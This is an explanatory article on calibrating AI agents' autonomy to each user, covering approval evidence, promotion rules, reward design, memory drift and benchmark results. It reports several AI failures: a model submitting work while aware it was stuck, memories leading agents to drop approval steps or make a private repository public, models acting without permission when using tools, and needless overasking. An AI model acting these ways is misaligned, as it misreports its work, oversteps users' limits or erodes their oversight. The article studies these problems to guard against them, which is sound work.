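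A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, people chose one of the two "ask me next time" answers about 55% of the time. The 85.1% therefore shows how well software can guess decisions that people were willing to settle in advance. It doesn't show that software can tell when someone wants to be asked, which setting an autonomy level requires.

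Some of the participants' answers may also have been mistakes. When the assistant requested data it didn't need but participants thought the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A predictor that matched their answers perfectly would repeat any such mistakes, so predictions like these are best used to choose a starting level or suggest a rule.

### When setting up an agent creates too much trust

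Answering questions about their preferences may lead users to trust an agent too much. In Fell's study, a language model wrote a description of each participant from a survey about their values, home and attitudes. Each participant corrected the description in an interview of about an hour, answered three questions about energy, and then saw how an agent using the description answered the same questions. If the answers differed substantially, the description was updated with the participant's comments and the agent answered again.

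Ten of the 12 participants later strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell gave participants and their agents new scenarios, some agents agreed with their user on every one and others on almost none. The agents never chose a neutral answer, as some participants did, and they tended to take stronger positions than their users.

Some of the worst matches concerned a proposal to slow down electric-car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the user opposed it. Opponents worried they might need the car urgently. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents could rely only on general values.

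Fell suggests that taking part made people trust their agents too much. These people had seen only a few tests, and the agent usually did well on them in the end. People may also value something more because they helped make it, or they may recognise themselves in a description that would fit almost anyone.

The study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that taking part caused participants' trust. Participants' opinions on an unfamiliar subject may also have changed between the interview and the survey. But the study shows that a user can be pleased with the set-up while the agent misjudges what she wants.

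A designer can reduce this risk by saving two or three questions about new situations until after the set-up. The agent predicts the passenger's answers, and she sees the predictions only after she has answered. If the agent was right about seats but wrong about refunds, she has a reason to give it more freedom with seats only. The settings page should also mark any kind of task the set-up didn't cover, and the agent should keep asking about those tasks.

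### How much an approval counts

When a user approves an action, the agent learns something about whether she wanted it. How much it learns depends on how often she would also approve an action she didn't want:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of wanted actions she approves ÷ share of unwanted actions she approves)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the passenger wants extra legroom, which is odds of 7 to 3. The testers in Anthropic's planted-command study approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If she approves unwanted actions at the same rate, and approves everything she does want, her approval multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.864, or 1.16, and raises the agent's estimate from 70% to 73%. If she approves only 10% of the actions she doesn't want, her approval multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the estimate to 96%.

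Real users may fall between approving everything and approving only what they want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve every action approved 94.1% of the actions their task required and 40.3% of the overreach, meaning actions that went beyond the task. If users wanted the required actions and didn't want the overreach, an approval multiplied the odds that an action was wanted by about 2.3. This is only a rough guide, because some people liked actions that went beyond the task.

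Refusals were stronger evidence than approvals. The same people refused 5.9% of required actions and 59.7% of overreach, so a refusal divided the odds by about 10. Almost three approvals would be needed to cancel out one refusal, so an agent has good reason to lower its autonomy level faster than it raises it.

Someone who isn't reading her prompts approves the sixteenth for the same reason as the first, so her approvals can't be counted as independent evidence. If they were independent, and each multiplied the odds by 1.16, 16 approvals would multiply them by about 10.

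Suppose there is a 50% chance that the passenger reads her prompts and catches 90% of unwanted actions, and a 50% chance that she approves everything unread. If she doesn't want the agent to buy extras, she still has a 55% chance of approving one and a 50% chance of approving 20 in a row. One approval therefore multiplies the odds that she wants extras by about 1.8, and 20 approvals multiply them by only about 2, which is the limit for any number of approvals under these assumptions.

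An agent should count a long run of approvals in which the user only taps "yes" as little more than one approval, and it should never increase its autonomy on that evidence alone. If a passenger changes her seat from 14C to 14A before approving, her approval should count for more, because she has at least read that part of the prompt. A tap one second after a long prompt appears should count for almost nothing.

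Knowing the risks doesn't make a user attentive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 73% of 201 developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of approving actions without close review were 2.76 times those of the other developers (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents and how the researchers had recruited them. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

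Developers whose agents had more autonomy also approved more of the remaining requests without close review. If greater autonomy partly causes this, then each increase makes the user's later approvals weaker evidence for increasing it again.

Even if the passenger thought carefully before approving an action, her approval shows only that she wanted it. She may also have wanted to be asked, so repeated approvals justify at most offering her a standing rule that lets the agent act without asking.

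### Rules for promotion and demotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for raising and lowering an agent's autonomy level. The agent has a separate level for each skill. Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company developing such a system for professionals.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watch and learn, without producing any work | Guides the agent |
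| Sandbox | Draft work in isolation | Reviews all of it |
| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves it before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the work | Steps in when something unusual happens |

The main evidence is the correction rate, which is the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct. The system calculates it for groups of outputs of a fixed size. Moving out of the observation stage needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Each later promotion has these conditions:

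- The correction rate is lower than it was three groups earlier.
- It is at or below a set maximum.
- If the system has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the latest outputs pass.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

The system automatically lowers the agent's autonomy level if the correction rate goes above a limit or if the agent's requests differ too much from familiar ones. To regain the level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, including getting a new authorisation.

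Suppose an agent works on seat changes in groups of 20, and the passenger corrects six in the first group, then four, three and one in the next three groups. The correction rate has fallen from 30% to 5%. If the maximum rate for moving to a higher autonomy level is 10%, the agent can ask her to approve the move.

An agent that made no mistakes in any of the four groups would fail the requirement to improve, because its error rate can't fall below zero. A designer could drop this requirement for an agent whose error rate has been low from the start.

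The rules also require many examples of the agent's work. In the example, the agent needs 80 seat changes before it can qualify, which would take 20 years for someone who makes four a year. For rare tasks, the designer has to rely on what the user says and on how much harm a mistake would do.

Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring how engaged the reviewer is and occasionally planting a test. The same problem could make demotion too slow. Once the agent works autonomously, the user looks at fewer of its outputs and so corrects fewer, even if the quality is falling. She would need to review a random sample for the correction rate to reflect the agent's quality.

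The pilot used an AI model to score answers to 40 to 60 prompts, and the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had learned a professional's methods. It didn't test whether the rules promote the right agents at the right time. The most useful part of the proposal is probably that an agent needs evidence and permission to gain autonomy but loses it automatically. Requiring permission also protects a user who thinks the agent is competent but still wants to choose for herself.

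### When words, habits and judgement differ

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a principle to the spec in September 2025 that an agent should act within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. That scope covers the agent's actions, intermediate goals and costs. Allowing implicit agreement leaves open whether a habit of approving things counts as agreement.

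OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models have to understand what people intend as well as the specific instructions they give. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision includes a part called "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what a person wants.

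Memory is useful when an instruction is vague. If the passenger says "the usual seat", the agent should look up where she normally sits. Using memory to override a clear instruction is much harder to justify. A sensible rule is that the agent may do no more than her words allow, and her habits can make it more cautious but never less. Once she has expressed a considered judgement, the agent should follow that instead.

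With the lounge pass, the passenger's words and habits conflicted, and the agent had to keep asking because she had told it to.

The conflict can also go the other way. She says "just handle the hotels", then cancels three of the five that the agent books. The agent has permission to book but is choosing badly. It should pause and ask whether she wants to see hotels before it books them. If she says no, it can carry on, since the money and the trip are hers.

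Her considered judgement is the most difficult to handle, because the agent can only estimate it. Suppose she set a limit of $140, the last seat costs $150, her phone is off, and missing the meeting would cost her thousands. A good human assistant might pay the extra $10, and she would probably be grateful. This supports letting an agent act on what she would want.

But an agent that crosses a limit whenever it is sure will also cross it when it is sure but wrong, so she can't rely on any limit she sets. If she wants more flexibility, she can say in advance that the agent may go 10% over when it can't reach her, and the agent should suggest this when she sets the limit. Without that permission, the agent should hold the seat if the airline allows it, keep trying to reach her, and otherwise let the seat go.

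Stated preferences also have weaknesses, because people may set rules in a hurry and talking to an agent can change their minds. One of Fell's participants opposed automated control of appliances until he read his agent's answer, and then concluded that he mainly objected to control by someone else. The agent may have helped him understand his own view or persuaded him to adopt a new one.

An agent has a conflict of interest when it tries to persuade a user to give it more autonomy. It should show her what happened on her last few trips, ask which decisions she would have liked to make, and only then suggest a level.

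### Users who want few checks

Some users will want almost no prompts, and the case for doing as they ask is strong when the risk is their own. The passenger knows better than any designer how much a wasted $100 would bother her and how much she hates interruptions. A prompt she doesn't read also does very little to protect her, as we saw with the ask-or-act rule. If her agent keeps asking anyway, she may switch to a less careful one.

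Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, supports a good deal of deference to users. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally to favour their autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only the person asking for help. It also wants Claude to care about people's long-term well-being, which can weigh against deference.

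One reason to protect her is that she may not have really chosen the risk. She may have turned off her prompts only because they wore her out, as some users did in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. She may also underestimate a rare but large loss. And she may have chosen the setting when the agent could only search for flights, before it had access to her bank account.

The agent can address most of these problems without overruling her. When she turns off purchase prompts, it can tell her once what it could buy without asking and how much it could spend. It can choose refundable tickets where they cost about the same, send a daily summary, and ask again when it gains a new power. If she still wants no prompts for ordinary spending, the agent should respect that. This approach also fits what OpenAI now calls human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability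 to understand, choose and act for themselves.

A delay and a second confirmation are reasonable before an agent does something that could cause a user a loss she couldn't recover from, such as transferring most of her savings, even if she has turned off every prompt. She may be tired, or a fraudster may be hurrying her. If she wants to make the transfer, she loses perhaps a day, but if she doesn't, the delay could keep her from losing her savings. This is paternalistic, and it is acceptable only because the delay is short, the loss would be permanent, and she still makes the decision.

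### Limits that users cannot lower

A user can accept risks only for herself. Turning off approval prompts doesn't entitle the agent to give a stranger her cousin's medical details, or to delete a database that her colleagues depend on. Prompting her wouldn't solve the problem either, because the approval has to come from the person affected. If she asks the agent to change a colleague's flight as well as her own, it needs the colleague's permission.

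Fixed limits make sense for serious harm, for other people's money and private information, and for actions that break the law or an employer's rules. Some effects on other people don't need a fixed limit. For example, an email asking a hotel for a late check-in takes up a receptionist's time, but few people would want an agent to refuse to send it. Users can add stricter limits of their own.

Other fixed limits should protect the passenger's ability to change her mind. The agent should never raise its own autonomy level, hide what it has done, or disable the stop button or the record of its actions. She can silence the notifications, but the record should continue. Without the record, she could give up control today and be unable to take it back later.

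OpenAI's model of authority also includes some limits that users cannot change. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI also wants its models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, says the October revision changed the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects.

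These documents may not settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is close to the old one in substance, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model or a reader much about such cases.

The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models sometimes fall short. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. OpenAI has said its models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. This is another reason to enforce a user's autonomy level with software outside the model.

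### The provider's own interest

The company that supplies an agent may gain from setting the autonomy level too high. An agent that rarely stops to ask for approval feels faster and gets more use, and if the company earns a commission on purchases, every approval request is a chance for the user to say no. The company can also gain from setting the level too low, because after a bad purchase it can point out that the user approved it, even if the request gave her very little information.

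Some of Fell's participants said they would distrust an energy agent provided by a self-interested party, such as their energy supplier. Such an agent could shift a household's electricity use to suit the supplier and describe this as the household's preference. A single user would find a slight bias hard to detect, because it shows up only when someone compares many users with their agents. The car-charging answers in Fell's study were all biased in one direction, although nothing suggests that anyone intended this.

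Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that commercial success pays for its research and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec in September 2025, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the section as a commitment to put users' benefit ahead of revenue. Such commitments govern how a model should behave, but they do less to constrain the product team that picks the starting autonomy level, writes the prompts and decides where the settings page goes.

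A company can make its own influence easier to see by publishing the starting level for each kind of task, explaining how it chose that level, and reporting how often its agent proposes more or less freedom. It can also keep sales targets out of those proposals. Raising and lowering a level should take the same effort. If a user can raise a level with one tap but needs five to lower it, the company's data will overstate how much freedom its users want to give.

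## Training an agent to follow each user's level

Software outside the model can block a payment the passenger hasn't approved, but some decisions never pass through that software. Suppose she lets her agent send emails, and in an email telling the hotel she will be late, the agent agrees to a $40 fee for holding the room. Only the model could have detected that this email would commit her money.

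To follow her level, the model first has to recognise which decisions are hers. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) suggests that an agent can choose a $6 pack of batteries because a mistake costs little, but that people need to oversee choices with high stakes or permanent effects. They also need to judge choices that involve personal values, even if an agent has narrowed the options. The hotel fee is small, but the decision may still be hers because the agent may not be able to take back its promise.

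The model also has to work out how much control a user wants. She may have told it not to agree to any fees, or rewritten its last three emails before letting it send them.

The agent then has to act on the user's level in the middle of a task, perhaps long after she gave her instructions. Salerno and colleagues recommend keeping limits in place when an agent changes its plan. The agent also has to act on problems it notices. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail when information is missing. In 45% of one group of failures by Claude Opus 4.6, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

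### Turning preferences into actions

To train or test these skills, a designer needs a way to tell whether an agent followed a preference. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 settings for how a user wants an agent to behave. A user may want to approve every action, approve related actions together, or approve nothing. She may want the agent to act on its own initiative within the task's scope or to wait for an explicit go-ahead. Other settings cover how much she sees of the agent's choices and what the agent does when something fails.

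In PrefIx, an agent asks for confirmation by calling a tool, just as it would to send an email. The log therefore lists its questions alongside its other actions, and a grader can check whether they come in the order the user's setting requires. For example, if a passenger wants to approve every action, the agent should ask before buying the ticket and ask again before emailing the hotel.

Li and colleagues tested four models with simulated users who revealed their preferences only through how they talked. When the models could read an earlier conversation with the user, their average rating for fitting the user's preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. For most models, the biggest improvement was in how much they showed the user. They improved less on initiative, which is closer to knowing when to wait for the user.

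Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, because only the models that saw a history were warned that needless interaction would count against them. The same four models also did the rating, although their scores for fit agreed fairly well with those of five volunteers who rated 20 conversations. Li and colleagues suggest using PrefIx's score for fit as a training reward, though they don't train a model themselves.

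### Learning from simulated people

A new agent has little data about its user and may lose her trust through early mistakes. Xuan, Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small assistant on simulated people before adapting it to individuals (*After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, 2026). They took 1,000 personas from a dataset based on US census statistics and had a language model write a week of activities for each. The assistant made proposals at various moments, and the simulated person explained whether each was welcome and how the assistant should have behaved.

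This produced about 100,000 training examples, each labelled with the kinds of preference that mattered in it, such as timing, communication style or autonomy level (for example, "Always ask before purchases over $50"). The model learned to identify the relevant kinds of preference and to write a suitable response.

In simulated tests, the untrained model's choice to speak up or stay silent matched the user's wishes 14% of the time. Training on responses alone raised this to 39%, and training on the labels as well raised it to 82%. The untrained model was a weak baseline, since choosing at random would have matched about half the time. But the gap between 39% and 82% suggests that teaching a model why a response suits someone helps.

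The second stage adapts the assistant to one user by adjusting the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing a response. When the user rejects or ignores a suggestion and describes what she wanted instead, the system compares the activity for the two texts. It then changes later responses like this:

adjusted activity = usual activity + strength × (average for what she wanted − average for what she rejected)

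Repeated complaints increase the strength. This raised the match from 82% to about 88%, close to the 90% that Xuan and colleagues reached by retraining the model on each user's preferences.

An approval alone doesn't trigger an adjustment, so a user who taps "yes" without reading won't give the agent more freedom. But an adjustment fades if no recent feedback supports it. Suppose the passenger objects to the hotel fee and the agent starts asking about fees. She then has no reason to object, so the adjustment could fade until the agent accepts fees without asking again. Fading may be fine for a preference about tone, but a spending limit should stay until she changes it.

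### A small policy for each user

Another approach leaves the main model unchanged and trains a much smaller program to direct it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, built such a program, called FABLE. For each request, it decides what the main model should remember, whether it should check information or ask for a missing fact, and how it should respond. It scores each combination of these choices:

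expected score = default score − cost + adjustment for this user

FABLE learns only the adjustment, and it applies what it learns about one combination to others. If a user dislikes being asked a question in one situation, asking also scores lower in similar situations. The user's answers during setup provide the first adjustments, and later reactions can revise them.

FABLE has to experiment to find out what a user likes. It randomly draws one plausible set of adjustments, favoring more likely ones, and chooses the combination that scores best under it. Beforehand, the surrounding system removes any combination that would break a permission or skip a mandatory confirmation. Jin and colleagues explain that heavily penalizing these combinations instead would be less safe, because an optimistic draw could outweigh the penalty. If a passenger has said "ask before buying extras", the agent can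 learn how she likes to be asked but can't experiment with not asking.

In simulated customer-service tasks, FABLE raised the average fit score from 0.44 to 0.72 out of 1. Without the set-up information, the score reached only 0.55. FABLE had no clear effect on how often the agent completed the task.

The fit score measured only whether responses were as brief or detailed as the simulated user wanted. It may be harder to learn when a user wants to be asked about a decision such as a purchase, because few tasks involve one, while the agent can learn about length from every response. A small policy would probably need good set-up questions or data from similar users to learn about rare decisions.

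### Rewarding useful questions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that received higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on success, an agent that guesses a missing fact correctly gets the same reward as one that asks the user.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a model on coding and research tasks whose instructions they had deliberately made vague. They cut the coding instructions from an average of 194 words to 11. A simulated user had the full instructions and could answer the agent's questions. The reward had three parts:

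- **Task success:** a score for completing the task correctly.
- **Effort:** a bonus of 0.05 if every question was easy to answer, minus 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would take her real work.
- **Preferences:** a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's preference about questions, and a penalty for breaking it. If she wanted no questions, asking any cost the agent 1 point.

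The table shows the results for finding the parts of a program that needed changing. All scores are out of 100.

| Training reward | Task score | Low effort for the user | Followed her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

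Rewarding only success produced the best task score but made the agent worse at following users' preferences. When trained with all three parts of the reward, the agent also learned when to ask questions. It went from asking in 50% of vague coding tasks to asking in 100%, while still asking little when the instructions were complete.

The size of the penalties also mattered. In early tests without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 2.39 were good. Penalties reduced this to 0.81 questions, of which 0.72 were good, removing almost all the bad questions but also most of the good ones. Adding the bonus raised the total to 1.10 questions, of which 1.02 were good.

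Trinh and colleagues used a reward that encouraged the agent to ask more questions. The agent earned 0.3 for a question about information it needed and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. On these figures alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A final reward for the share of missing information the agent had found further encouraged it to ask.

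After training on 120 tasks, the model found more of the missing information on new tasks, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so some of this skill seems to be general.

Both experiments taught agents to ask for missing facts. They don't show that an agent would learn to ask permission when it already knows everything it needs, as it might when only one seat is left to buy.

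### Setting the price of each mistake

A reward for permission questions could look like this:

reward = task score − o × needless questions − u × missed questions

Here o is the penalty for over-asking and u is the penalty for under-asking. The agent misses a question when it doesn't ask about a decision the user wanted a say in, even if it chooses well. For example, the email that OpenClaw sent to a professor without a preview would count as a miss for every student who wanted to see it first.

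Suppose there is a probability q that the passenger wants a say in an action. If the agent asks, its expected penalty is (1 − q)o. If it acts, its expected penalty is qu. Other things being equal, it earns more by asking when

q > o ÷ (o + u)

A trained model may never calculate q, but the reward favours behaviour that fits this rule.

Suppose a rebooking involves five actions. The chance that the passenger wants a say is 5% for choosing an aisle seat, 15% for telling the hotel she will be late, 30% for claiming a refund on the old ticket, 60% for paying $60 to check a bag, and 95% for buying a non-refundable ticket. The table shows how the ratio of the penalties changes what the agent does.

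| Under-asking penalty : over-asking penalty | Asks if q is above | Asks about | Needless questions per 100 trips | Missed questions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 80% | Ticket | 5 | 110 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | Ticket, bag | 45 | 50 |
| 4 : 1 | 20% | Ticket, bag, refund | 115 | 20 |
| 9 : 1 | 10% | Ticket, bag, refund, hotel | 200 | 5 |

No ratio removes both kinds of mistake. The agent can reduce both only by better predicting what this passenger wants. Training should therefore include the same task with users who want different levels of control, so that the agent earns a good reward only if it asks one user about the refund and doesn't ask another.

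The ratio can also vary by task, for example 9 to 1 for payments and 1 to 1 for seats. But whether the agent obeys a user's explicit instruction to ask shouldn't depend on the reward. Otherwise, a high enough task score could make disobeying the user worthwhile.

Some scores penalize questions heavily. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores household robots by dividing their accuracy by one plus the number of questions they ask per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, while one that asks a question at every step and is always right scores 0.50. A robot trained to maximize this score could learn to guess instead of asking.

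### Learning from careless approvals and silence

If an agent earns a reward for each approval, it can wrongly learn that people want actions they approved without reading the prompt. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's planted-command test, so this training would have rewarded the agent for those commands.

An agent can also be misled by the lack of feedback when it stays silent. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, developed Coco, a desktop assistant that offers help without being asked and learns from whether users engage with its offers or dismiss them. The researchers warn that, with only these signals, Coco could learn to make fewer offers and so receive less feedback. They therefore had it look back for times when it had stayed silent but the user then got stuck or asked an AI for help. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's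 score for timing its offers rose from 0.20 to 0.52 out of 1.

An agent that needs approval may also ask too rarely. If it stops asking a passenger about hotels, she has no prompts to refuse, so she may look satisfied even if she wanted to choose. One warning sign is that prompts become rarer but cancellations, corrections or complaints don't fall. A designer can treat a quick cancellation as a sign that the agent should perhaps have asked, and can ask some users afterwards which decisions they had wanted to make.

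### When simulated users are too helpful

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with their trained agent. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other models tested, and people thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of its sessions. They rated the agent 3.75 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before this training.

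But the trained agent asked real people more hard questions than the other models did, even though it had rarely asked simulated users such questions. Some participants also complained that it asked generic questions or went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. A real person may not know the answer to a question that the simulated user could answer from its full instructions.

Results can also depend on which model plays the user. When Sun and colleagues tried five models in this role, the agent's task score stayed between 55 and 58, but its score for requiring little user effort ranged from 75 to 89. They call the differences slight, which is a fairer description of task success than of user effort.

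The simulated people in Xuan and colleagues' study differed from real ones in other ways. Work and productivity made up 24% of their activities, compared with 6.5% for similar people in a US time-use survey. Human raters judged 7.7% of a sample of the preferences unusable and another 24.9% borderline. The researchers also tested the assistant with 34 real people, who more often preferred the personalised responses but were reacting to illustrated stories instead of living with the assistant.

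A designer could make simulated users more realistic by having some of them ignore prompts, approve without reading, answer late or change their minds. If an agent does well with simulated users but real users keep correcting it, more training with the same simulation may make the problem worse.

### Rewards that change how often an agent asks

A reward for speed discourages questions because the agent has to wait for answers. Suppose a designer sets the over-asking penalty at 0.1 and the under-asking penalty at 0.4. The agent should ask if there is more than a 20% chance that the user wants a say. If each question also costs 0.3 because of the delay, the threshold becomes

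(0.3 + 0.1) ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

The agent now behaves as if asking too often were four times as bad as asking too rarely, although the designer intended the opposite. During training, the agent would finish tasks faster and ask fewer questions, including fewer of the questions that users wanted. The simplest solution is to exclude the time the agent spends waiting for an answer from the measured task time.

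Training can also make an agent ask too many questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations after it trained on tasks with a simulated user, some of which required follow-up questions. The developers reduced the problem by penalizing the model for needless follow-ups and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

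Penalties like these could cause trouble if they also applied to requests for permission. An agent usually doesn't need to end an answer with "Would you like more detail?", but the passenger may want it to ask "Shall I pay the $40 fee?" The grade should depend on her level and what the agent is about to do, as well as whether its message contains a question.

### Memories that affect unrelated choices

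An agent that remembers a user's preferences may apply them where they don't belong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 105 simulated work tasks. One task tested whether an agent that knew the user liked to skim novels would choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

Researchers compared the choices each model made with no personal memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. With memories that showed a trait, the eight models changed between 38% and 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Some tasks tested whether a personal trait would lead an agent to remove an approval step, so a memory could reduce the user's control without her asking.

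These rates describe a worst case, because the researchers refined the tasks to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the available settings. When the researchers swapped memories between tasks to remove this overlap, the effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

Real tools have similar weaknesses. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as vulnerable. Attempts to cause drift then succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, an agent changed a private code repository to public, exposing code covered by health-privacy rules.

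Memories can also lead an agent to make a personal choice for its user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 choices that depended on the user's values. With neutral memories, at most 3% of answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. Such answers were more common when the memory suggested that the user liked short answers, and most common when it contained a planted preference. A passenger who once asked for shorter messages might therefore get "Take the train" when she wanted to compare it with the flight, and she wouldn't know why.

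Dabas and colleagues found that the memories pushed a model's internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be hasty or thrifty. Xuan and colleagues' method deliberately makes a similar adjustment, so a designer who uses it should check that a complaint about one task doesn't change the agent's behaviour in unrelated tasks.

To detect drift, a designer can run the same task with the user's memories, with neutral memories and with none, then compare the tool settings and final answers. The agent should store each memory with its source and the tasks it covers, because memory software often drops that context. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem, so the agent should keep the user's autonomy levels in a separate list that its memories can't change.

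## Checking that the level is right

An agent can earn a high training reward and still misjudge how much say a user wants. Designers therefore have to check the agent before release and keep checking it after people start using it. A common test is to show a model proposed actions, ask whether it would take each one, and count how often its answers match people's. Pochampally used DelegationBench to find out how far designers can trust these scores.

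### What an agreement score can hide

Ten models judged each of the 156 scenarios five times. Their answers matched the three students' majority view between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time, depending on the model. Pochampally then wrote a crude keyword rule. Under this rule, the agent should request a missing fact if the text contains one of 15 set phrases, ask permission if a risk word appears outside the user's instruction, and otherwise act. The rule matched the majority in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did.

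Pochampally wrote the keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a bad policy can score well. The rule's weakness shows in 48 matched pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, or who will see the result. In one pair, an agent tidying a Downloads folder either moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. The rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs, whereas each model became less willing to act in 22 to 34.

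A bigger reaction isn't always better, since the students' votes shifted in the expected direction in only 20 pairs. When the user hadn't requested the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, compared with 28 points for the students' votes. A model that reacts this strongly may be asking users too often.

The pairs also need checking. Of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, 13 changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those 13, the effect of higher stakes on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 41.7 to 12.0 points.

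A designer can write pairs of similar test cases for an AI travel agent, such as the same $140 ticket in refundable and nonrefundable versions. Some pairs should differ only in a detail that doesn't matter, such as the airline's name, to check that the agent's decision stays the same. To test autonomy levels, the designer can change only the user. If one passenger wants to approve refundable tickets and another doesn't, the agent should ask only the first.

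The format of the test can also make a model look much more or less cautious. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five formats, including a shorter menu, a menu with its options in varying order, and an open question. The share of "act" answers moved by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B but by no more than 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Varying the order of the options is an easy improvement, and it brought every model closer to the students' votes.

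### Models ask less when they act

Pochampally also gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools. The models could ask the user a question, but all ten asked less often than they had when judging a proposed action. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Agreed with the students' majority | Acted when the majority would not | Asked permission when judging | Asked when using tools |
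|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the best agreement on the judging test and seemed the least likely to act without permission, so a designer who relied on that test would choose it. But once it had tools, it asked less often than any other model in the table.

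The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the two tests differed in several ways. The judging test showed the action and listed permission as an option. In the tool test, the model had to work out the action itself, and nothing mentioned permission. Real use is more like the tool test, so designers should give its results more weight.

People should also check some of the grading. A rule that required every detail of a tool call to match accepted only 59% of the calls, mostly because it rejected calls that differed in formatting. One reviewer judged that about 94% of the calls did what the scenario intended, and another put the figure at about 96%.

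### Clear rules and unclear wishes

The same kinds of model did almost perfectly when Pochampally gave them explicit rules. One rule let the agent move a meeting if all attendees were employees, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Three models scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. None attempted a forbidden action.

These cases were easier because the rule covered both acting and asking, and the scenario supplied every relevant fact. The model only had to apply the rule, whereas in the original scenarios it had to guess what an unknown user would allow. This is a good reason to turn a passenger's wishes into rules such as "ask before buying a non-refundable ticket". But each case was one short decision, so the results don't show that an agent will still follow a rule 40 steps into a task.

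Where there is no rule, the students' disagreement limits what a score can show. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70. An agent that matched the majority in all 149 would still have disagreed with about 16% of the students' answers. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student 77.9% of the time and with another 52.7%, so the same agent could suit one user and annoy or alarm another.

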